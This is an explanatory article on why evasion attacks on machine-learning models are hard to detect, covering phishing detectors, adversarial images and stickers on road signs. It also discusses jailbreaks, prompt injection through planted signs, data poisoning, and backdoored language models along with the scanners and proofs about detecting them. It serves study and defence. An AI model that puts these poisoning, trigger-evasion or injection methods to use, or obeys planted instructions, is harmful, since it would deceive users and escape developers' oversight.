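# Why evasion attacks on deployed AI models are hard to detect

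## What an evasion attack is and what detecting one means

An evasion attack is an input crafted to make a trained machine-learning model err or misbehave, without changing the model itself. The input may be a photograph, a road sign, a web page, a computer program or a paragraph of text. Models now filter email, compare faces with identity documents, read road signs for cars and carry out written instructions, and in each of these jobs someone could benefit from a wrong answer. Many attacks go unnoticed at the time, partly because of how models process inputs and partly because of the conditions they work under once deployed.

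Phishing pages, which imitate a known brand's site to collect passwords or card numbers, are a well-documented case. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a large security company's phishing detector. Given a web address, the system uses several deep-learning models to measure how closely the page resembles the real pages of brands on the company's list. It treats a page identical to one of these as the brand's own. For any other page, it uses the highest confidence score across all the brands. If the score is high, the system blocks the page as an imitation of that brand. If the score is low, the page resembles none of the brands, and the system lets it through as harmless. If the score falls in between, the system shows the page to the user, to avoid blocking an honest site by mistake, and queues it for review by a human analyst.

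The attacker therefore needs a page that still looks like PayPal to a customer but scores below the upper threshold. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined pages that a commercial detector of this sort had been uncertain about. There were some 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone, and most were unlike anything in the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a lower count for the same case, 4,600 uncertain pages, including 100 that had been deliberately altered. Attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and these crude changes were enough to lower the score.

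Phishing pages that evaded the software often fooled people too. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 participants screenshots of 18 phishing pages that had got past the upper threshold, mixed with two genuine pages. Without mentioning phishing, they asked whether each was the page of a popular brand. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the phishing pages averaged about 4, and participants who knew the brand were slightly easier to fool. The test favoured the attacker somewhat, since participants had no context beyond the screenshot and the most convincing fakes came first.

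### Attacks before and after release

An evasion attack targets a model after its release. The attacker controls only the model's inputs and does not change its parameters, the numbers set during training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the parameters before release, which leaves something there that a defender can at least look for.

A backdoor attack needs both stages. The attacker poisons the model during training so that it misbehaves only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the images' labels to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data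 and the inputs at deployment, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. At deployment, a backdoor attack looks much like evasion because both use a crafted input to make the model err. The difference is that evasion exploits a weakness left by ordinary training rather than one the attacker planted.

The boundary between the stages is less clear when operators keep retraining a model on the data it receives in service. Attack detectors for industrial plants often need this retraining because the plant's normal readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can shift what the detector classifies as normal, so that a later attack goes undetected.

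### What the attacker wants and knows

Security researchers class evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that the system keeps running but its outputs serve the attacker. Attacks on availability stop the system from serving anybody, and attacks on privacy extract information. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's survey of the field's first decade, also classifies attacks by how specific the attacker's goal is. An attacker may want to get one particular input past the model or any input at all, and may need one particular wrong answer or accept any wrong answer. The success rate can be much higher when any wrong answer will do. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a sticker on a coffee mug to make an image classifier label it a cash machine. The classifier did so in 71.4% of test photographs, and it labeled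 the mug as something other than a mug in all of them.

Researchers distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker knows the model's design, parameters and training data. Few outsiders know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to find out how badly a model can fail. In the "gray-box" setting, the attacker knows only part of this, such as the design but not the parameters. In the "black-box" setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, as any customer can.

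An attacker can do a lot with query access alone. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker with no inside information knows what task the model performs, and so has a fair idea of the data behind it. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector that entrants could only query, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, according to Apruzzese and colleagues.

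They also searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used gradients, which show what small change to an input would most change a model's answer, and found none. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on that finding for systems that monitor computer networks for intruders, and argues that real attackers lack the access such methods need. This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent, because an attack that nobody noticed would not be in the database.

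### From spam to invisible changes

Research on evasion grew out of spam filtering. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear classifier, a filter that adds up weighted features such as words, and leave the message readable. In practice, spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, and when defenders started extracting that text, the spammers covered the images with random noise. In 2013 two groups independently turned the search for such changes into a mathematical optimisation problem. Biggio and colleagues evaded detectors of malicious PDF files, some of them with as few as five modifications, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep neural networks with changes to images that a person could not see, and coined the term "adversarial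 examples". Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from that discovery and rediscovered things already known from spam and malware.

An adversarial example, in the sense now usual, is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model misreads it while a person still reads it correctly. To say how slightly, researchers choose a way of measuring the distance between the original and the altered version. They then set a limit, the perturbation size ε (epsilon), on how far the attacker may go. A computer stores a grey picture as one brightness value per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Here is a picture of only four pixels, with two altered versions:

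| Version | Pixel values | Pixels changed | Largest single change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120, 200, 64, 30 | – | – | – |
| A | 123, 197, 67, 27 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 210, 200, 64, 30 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so for version A it is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. Version A changes every pixel by an amount that few people would notice. Version B changes only one pixel, from mid-grey to nearly white. Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure chosen. A rule that no pixel may change by more than ε = 8 allows A but not B, while a rule that only one pixel may change allows B but not A.

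Even a tight limit permits many altered versions of a picture. With ε = 8, each of these pixels can take 17 values, which gives 17⁴ = 83,521 permitted versions of a four-pixel picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so nobody can try every combination. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model handles correctly under the worst change allowed within ε. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 pictures correctly, but for 50 of those some permitted version leads to an error. Its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 45%. Biggio and Roli warn that the more accurate of two models on ordinary inputs may become the less accurate one as the permitted change grows.

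Pixel distance is a better measure of change for digital files than for physical objects. A camera may not register a change of 3 in brightness, so Eykholt and colleagues made their alteration visible and disguised it as graffiti. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers are a large change by most pixel measures, but a driver would hardly think about them.

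The researchers had built that classifier themselves and knew it completely. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although attacks on certain functions worked every time. One likely reason for the low rate is that once the cars detect a sign, they store it until they have driven past. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to work whenever the car might detect it during the approach.

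### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, divert it from its user's task. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" only for attacks on models that classify or predict, and they use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include instructions that the user types. But both attacks are evasion attacks in the wider sense, because they happen after release, work through the input and don't change the model's parameters. They are possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. For example, a request to summarize an email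 reaches the model as one run of text with the email itself.

There is no agreed way to measure how far an altered prompt is from the original in these attacks. Counting changed characters doesn't work, because adding the word "not" changes only a few characters but reverses a sentence's meaning, while a thorough paraphrase changes many and preserves it. Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that refused a request in plain English but complied when an attacker drew the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two prompts meant the same thing but looked very different.

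The change also doesn't need to be small. Someone writing a jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, and an instruction planted in a page can be a whole paragraph long if the user never looks at that page.

Attacks that use road signs can combine the two kinds. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked drones and vehicles that use vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. They placed signs with misleading instructions, which any passer-by could read, in view of the camera. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials on a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% on a driving system and 72.8% on simulated drone landings, and in at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) raises the same concern about wearable cameras, since a misleading poster could send the wearer into danger.

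A limit on perturbation size would not help here, because the model is supposed to act on some of the writing it sees and ignore the rest, and the number of altered pixels doesn't distinguish the two. In tests for *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model turned right because of an advertisement it should have ignored. In another scene, the model was told to drive forward and drove past a "Road Closed" sign it should have obeyed.

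### Four meanings of "detection"

People who say that an attack is hard to detect may have any of four things in mind.

The most direct way to detect an evasion attack is to flag the input. In this field, a detector is any test that flags or rejects inputs suspected of being attacks. The middle band in the phishing system flags pages as doubtful but doesn't reject them, so the user still sees them.

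A defender can also check the output, for instance by screening a chatbot's reply before the user sees it or a vehicle's planned manoeuvre before the vehicle carries it out. This works when the wrong output looks wrong. But a 45 mph limit is an ordinary output for a sign reader, so the label alone doesn't reveal the stickers.

When an attacker probes a model hundreds of times, the queries may look alarming only as a series. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The system also delays its verdict, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn from each attempt.

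Finally, someone may discover the attack afterwards. For *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) spent ten months studying emails that had passed every security layer at five companies before recipients spotted and reported them. Such a collection contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many went unnoticed. In 2022 US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Sometimes little evidence remains to be discovered. Burbano and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who removes the message once it has worked.

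An attack can count as detected in one sense and undetected in another. For example, a phishing page in the middle band is flagged but still reaches its victims, and an analyst who later reviews it adds it to the list of known fakes.

Two numbers describe how well a detector does. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags. Take an invented test with 100 inputs, 20 of them attacks:

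| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Legitimate inputs | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The detection rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the false alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Most detectors score each input and flag those that exceed a threshold, which the operator can adjust. Lowering the threshold might catch 18 of the 20 attacks but also flag 16 of the 80 legitimate inputs, raising the rates to 90% and 20%. In this test, 15 of the 19 flags are correct, but that depends on one input in five being an attack, and attacks are usually far rarer in live traffic.

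Filling in such a table requires knowing which inputs are attacks. Researchers know this in a laboratory because they made the attacks themselves. In deployment, the five missed attacks are among 81 inputs that nobody has a reason to check again, while the operator learns of false alarms when people complain that the system has blocked their pages or messages. Draganovic and colleagues report that operators of phishing detectors tune them to produce few false alarms, which lets a significant number of phishing pages through.

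## What a defender can inspect before release and after it

The common claim that evasion is harder to catch than poisoning is true for some kinds of poisoning, because they leave something for a defender to look for. Other kinds leave so little trace that a defender with the whole model and weeks to study it may still miss them.

### What each attack leaves behind

Poisoning leaves altered training data, altered parameters or both. A developer who still has the data can search it before release, and anyone with a copy of the model's files can test them for as long as they like. Some of these tests are far too slow for live use. In one that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the defender trains thousands of models as examples, then uses them to train a separate classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones.

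An evasion attack leaves the defender only a single input to inspect. The system has little time to check it before responding, since a car's sign reader has to react within moments and a chatbot's user is waiting for an answer. The operator can study the input later only if the system stored it and something distinguishes it from the rest of the traffic. The model itself shows no sign of the attack. Developers can detect changes to a model file with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number computed from the file that changes if even one byte does. After an evasion attack the fingerprint still matches, because the attacker never touched the file.

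The fingerprint can also match after poisoning. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer computed the fingerprint, so the check detects later edits or swaps. If the attacker tampered with the training data, the developer fingerprints a model that already contains the backdoor, and the model passes every later fingerprint check.

A defender also needs something clean to compare the suspect item with. For a model, this could be a set of trusted examples, an earlier version, or another model trained for the same task, though someone who downloads a model from a public repository may have no clean reference. For an evasion attack, the obvious comparison is the input before the attacker altered it, which usually only the attacker has. Phishing detectors are an exception because the security company keeps copies of the real pages that the fakes imitate.

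### Poisoning that lowers accuracy

Some attackers poison a model to make it useless. In an early example, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters by creating spam that contained long runs of words common in legitimate email. Filters trained on these messages associated those words with spam and blocked more legitimate email.

This kind of damage affects all kinds of inputs, so it shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Suppose a filter classifies 970 of 1,000 test emails correctly before retraining and only 850 after. The developer can see that something is wrong without knowing what the attacker did, or even that there was an attacker. The developer only needs a correctly labeled test set that the attacker hasn't touched.

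The same check can't reveal evasion. The attack doesn't change the model, so the model's score on the same test doesn't change either, and live inputs come without the correct answers needed to score its outputs.

### How data sanitisation works

Developers can defend against poisoning through data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious examples from the training set before training. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) explains that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, and that this difference makes them detectable.

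*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt et al., 2017) analyses a simple defence. The defender computes the centroid, or average position, of the training examples in each class. The defender then discards examples that lie beyond a chosen distance from their class's centroid and trains the model on the rest. A variant measures distance only along the line joining the two classes' centroids.

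An invented class has four clean examples, each described by two measurements. The attacker's examples all lie at (7, 2), and the defender discards any example more than 2.6 from the centroid.

| Example | Distance from centroid, one poisoned example | Distance from centroid, four poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (1, 2) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Clean (2, 1) | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Clean (2, 3) | 1.4 | 2.7 |
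| Clean (3, 2) | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Poisoned (7, 2) | 4.0 | 2.5 |

With one poisoned example, the defence works perfectly. With four, the centroid moves from (3, 2) to (4.5, 2), and the defender discards three of the clean examples and keeps all the poison. The example is exaggerated, because attackers rarely control half of a training set, but defenders often have to work out what is normal from data that includes the poison.

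Defenders can sanitise data in many other ways. One early method adds each example to the training set in turn and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. Another groups examples by the internal activity they produce in a trained neural network, because the poisoned ones may form their own cluster.

Data sanitisation works much better against attackers who don't plan for it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that many published attacks failed once the defender filtered out anomalies. They then designed three attacks that got past a broad range of filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss. They did this partly by placing poisoned examples close together, so that none looked isolated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker, because sanitisation works better when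 poison makes up a large share of the data and worse against small, stealthy attacks.

Sanitisation has one advantage over any filter on live inputs, because discarding good data by mistake does less harm than rejecting a legitimate request. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate their defence with a radius that discards 30% of the data. A developer with plenty of data might accept that, but no bank or email provider could turn away 30% of its customers' requests.

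### Backdoors that leave accuracy intact

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers only on a small set of chosen inputs, and a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. A model attacked in either way therefore gets its usual score on a test set that contains neither the chosen inputs nor the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and they cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that defence is impossible in some cases where the attacker targets a whole subgroup of inputs.

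The amount of poison can also be tiny. Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

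The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models still wrote normally without the trigger. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (short pieces of text a model reads), or 0.00016%.

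This makes sanitisation much harder. The largest model's training set would hold about 155 million clean documents if they were about as long as the poisoned ones. A filter with a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would flag about 155,000 of them, along with any of the 250 poisoned documents it caught. The developer could delete everything flagged and lose little clean data, but this would work only if the filter had caught nearly all the poisoned documents.

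One limit of the study is that gibberish is not very useful for an attacker to plant. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. But they found the same pattern when a 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from English to German after the trigger, and when a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests complied with them. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, to a degree that varied with how the poison had been mixed in.

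### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A defender without the training data can still examine the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that looks for triggers in language models without knowing what the trigger is or what it does. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing, 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, trigger included.
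2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the model process the trigger almost separately from the question, narrow the range of likely outputs, and change the answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of these ten, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

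The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tried the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when they saw the trigger. It found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, which is harder because the output varies. These are strong results, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time, and anyone scanning a large public repository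 would need a false-alarm rate much lower than one in five.

Microsoft's own summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Later tests show that detection depends heavily on the trigger being a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

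In *Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026), Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea ran the Microsoft scanner on 18 models whose backdoors had no trigger string. Each model inserted planted content, such as a particular name, whenever it did a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median score was 0.14, compared with 0.17 for eight clean models. The text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, so the models had memorised some of their poisoned training data, but there was no trigger to reconstruct. The scanner also missed two of four models that did have explicit triggers.

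The same researchers built a different test, which compares the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. It finds the tasks on which the two models differ most, then looks for words that keep appearing in the suspect model's answers but never in the base model's. It correctly reported 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 with the attacks that mattered most, in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

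Much of this success came from comparing each model with a clean base model. When the researchers specified which task to examine, the test detected 64 of the 108 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in 430 checks of clean models. Without the comparison, it flagged 107 of the 108 but also raised 96 false alarms. The test also depends on a list of candidate tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the test classified 100 of the 108 models as clean.

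Many defenders have no trusted base model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, made up of about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows what sort of bad behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison.

The simplest method the researchers tried was to add one candidate string at a time to about 150 prompts and see which string produced the bad behaviour most often. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list themselves, along with about 24,000 random tokens, so the result shows that a defender who happens to try the right string can often recognise it. It is weaker evidence about whether a defender would think to try that string, especially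 if the trigger is a long phrase or a topic.

Gradient-based searches never found the backdoor's trigger. They kept arriving at strings that would jailbreak the model with or without the backdoor. In one model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict, so the planted trigger hardly stood out. The ordinary weaknesses that make evasion possible can therefore hide a backdoor. The researchers had some success in distinguishing the trigger from ordinary jailbreak strings by measuring how each string affected the link between the model's parameters and its refusals.

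Hughes and colleagues also checked whether the backdoors damaged the models in other ways. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the average for matching clean models. Scores shifted by up to 10% on one of the tests, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The researchers suggest that defenders could use such shifts as a warning sign. But they could measure the shifts only because they had trained the clean models, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

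### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors would defeat any test that runs in a reasonable time. Past failures to detect backdoors could still be due to the particular tests used.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

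In mathematical terms, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. The dishonest one produces a classifier h* and a key. Given the key and any input x, the company can quickly compute a nearby input x′ for which h*(x′) = −h*(x). The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T is almost equally likely to raise an alarm for either classifier:

|Pr[T(h) = alarm] − Pr[T(h*) = alarm]| ≈ 0

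This guarantee depends on what the test can access. Under black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and receive the answers, while under white-box undetectability it also has access to the complete model, including every weight.

The black-box proof works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. They are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The researchers didn't try to hide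 the check from someone who reads the model's code, so an inspector might well notice it, but still couldn't use the backdoor without the key.

White-box undetectability is much stronger, and the researchers proved it only for certain simple networks. The main case is a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

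Here the gᵢ are the random weights and the wᵢ are the trained ones. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution that looks ordinary, except that for a secret vector k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input moves each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the final answer. A test that could tell these weights from honestly drawn ones would have to solve lattice problems, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do. The researchers obtained a similar result for another type of one-layer network by assuming that a different problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

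These proofs don't cover large networks in which training adjusts every layer, so they don't establish that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a language model from someone who can read its weights. With the white-box backdoor, the attacker also adds the same key k every time, so anyone who obtains an altered input and its original can recover k by subtracting the original from the altered input.

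The result also bears on evasion. Suppose a training method produced models with no adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, every input to the backdoored version would have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from the original.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reached another negative result, using statistics and no assumptions about computing power. They asked whether one detector could catch every possible backdoor, including those designed with that detector in mind. The detector is given a training set that is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and α is the probability that it classifies the set wrongly. Random guessing gives α = 0.5. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, then for any detector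 there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing.

If the number of possible examples is finite, say K, the detector needs a training set of at least N examples, where

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/2α) )

The number β sets how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. For example, suppose clean examples can take any of a million values with equal probability, while the attacker's come from a thousand of those values that the defender doesn't know. The overlap is then only β = 0.001, but a short list of examples looks much the same from either source, because every value on it could have come from clean data. The defender can start to tell them apart when values repeat, which happens much sooner with a thousand values than with a million. For an error rate of 10%, the formula requires at least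 40 examples.

That is easy to satisfy, but real data have far more possible values. With the same α and β, the formula requires at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for small grey images of handwritten digits, and 10¹⁸¹²⁵² for ordinary colour photographs. More clean data doesn't help, since the bound holds even for a detector that has the training set and the exact distribution of clean data. The only exceptions are very small tables of data.

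The theorem concerns detectors that must work in every situation. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific situations. The Microsoft scanner is an example, because it assumes a trigger that recurs in memorised text. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker, so an attacker who violates those assumptions may get through. They also criticise most published defences for being tested only on poisoned models, so nobody knows how often these defences would flag a clean one.

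### When the trigger arrives

A defender who misses a backdoor before release can then only try to catch the inputs that carry its trigger, which is much like catching evasion. In 2017, Gu and colleagues poisoned a sign reader so that it took stop signs with a sticker on them for speed limit signs. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers caused the same mistake in a model that nobody had poisoned. An operator with one photograph and one wrong label could not tell which attack had taken place. Pichler and colleagues extended their theorem to the detection of backdoored inputs, so no detector can recognise every possible one of these either.

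A backdoored input is sometimes easier to recognise than an evasive one, because training has given the model a consistent reaction to the trigger. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to study language models with planted backdoors. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes separated inputs that would activate the backdoor from other inputs with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers built the probes without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour.

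*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) takes this as a sign that finding a trigger and noticing when it takes effect are separate problems, and that a defender might manage the second without the first. It also cautions that the models were built for the experiment, and that an attacker who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a real defender wouldn't have. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes could do without such prompts, but a defender would still need some to test whether a probe worked on a new model.

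Whether evasion is harder to catch than poisoning therefore depends on the type of poisoning. Evasion is harder to catch than poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy, which a routine test exposes. It is also harder to catch than crude poison in data the developer still holds, or a fixed trigger in a model whose files the defender can inspect. In those cases the defender can work slowly and tolerate many false alarms, and neither is possible with live inputs.

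The claim fails for a backdoor that responds to a topic or a task when the defender has neither the model's training data nor a trusted earlier version. The defender has plenty of time before release but no reliable test, and after release has only a single odd input to examine, just as with evasion. Such a backdoor is in one respect a harder problem than evasion, because anyone can search a model for adversarial examples before release and get some idea of how vulnerable it is, but only someone with the key can trigger a backdoor that depends on a secret key.

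## Why people and models read the same input differently

An operator who suspects an input can ask a person to review it. Software can also check that the input is valid, for example that an image file opens and every pixel value is within the permitted range. Many attacks pass both checks because the model responds to details that people don't notice and the software allows. In other attacks, the model and the reviewer receive different images or text.

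### How small changes add up

Suppose a model recognises stop signs in greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds the results, and labels the image a stop sign if the total is above zero.

One image scores +1. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and lightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so the 10,000 changes together lower it by 2. The score is now −1, and the model no longer recognises the sign. A person would see no difference, because 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

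Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved with pixel changes of the same size. A random change would have to shift the score by 50 times the typical amount to reverse the answer, which wouldn't happen in any realistic number of trials. A developer could therefore test the model on millions of noisy images, never see it fail, and still know very little about how it would respond to changes chosen by an attacker.

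This explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Changing each of n inputs by ε can shift a model's weighted sum by at most εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. If the weights are similar in size, random changes of ε typically shift the sum by only about εm√n, so the gap widens as the number of inputs grows. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, the largest shift is about 388 times the typical random one.

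Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A simple linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction for the model. People can see the change but still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence scores did not reveal the errors.

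Training the network on images with random noise barely helped. The network still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered images, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Deep networks are not simple sums, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests how a network's output changes as an image moves in a straight line towards its adversarial version. The output departed from a straight line more often in that direction than in random ones, whereas under the linear explanation it would have changed steadily. The arithmetic still shows that a model can be vulnerable without being complicated, but it can't fully explain how deep networks fail, and it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

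### Patterns that predict well but that people don't perceive

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the patterns evasion attacks exploit are often useful for classification. Developers train a classifier to be accurate, so it uses anything in the images that helps predict the label. A dog's ears help, but so might a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs, and ordinary training does not favour the ears over the texture.

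"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but does not stay useful under those changes.

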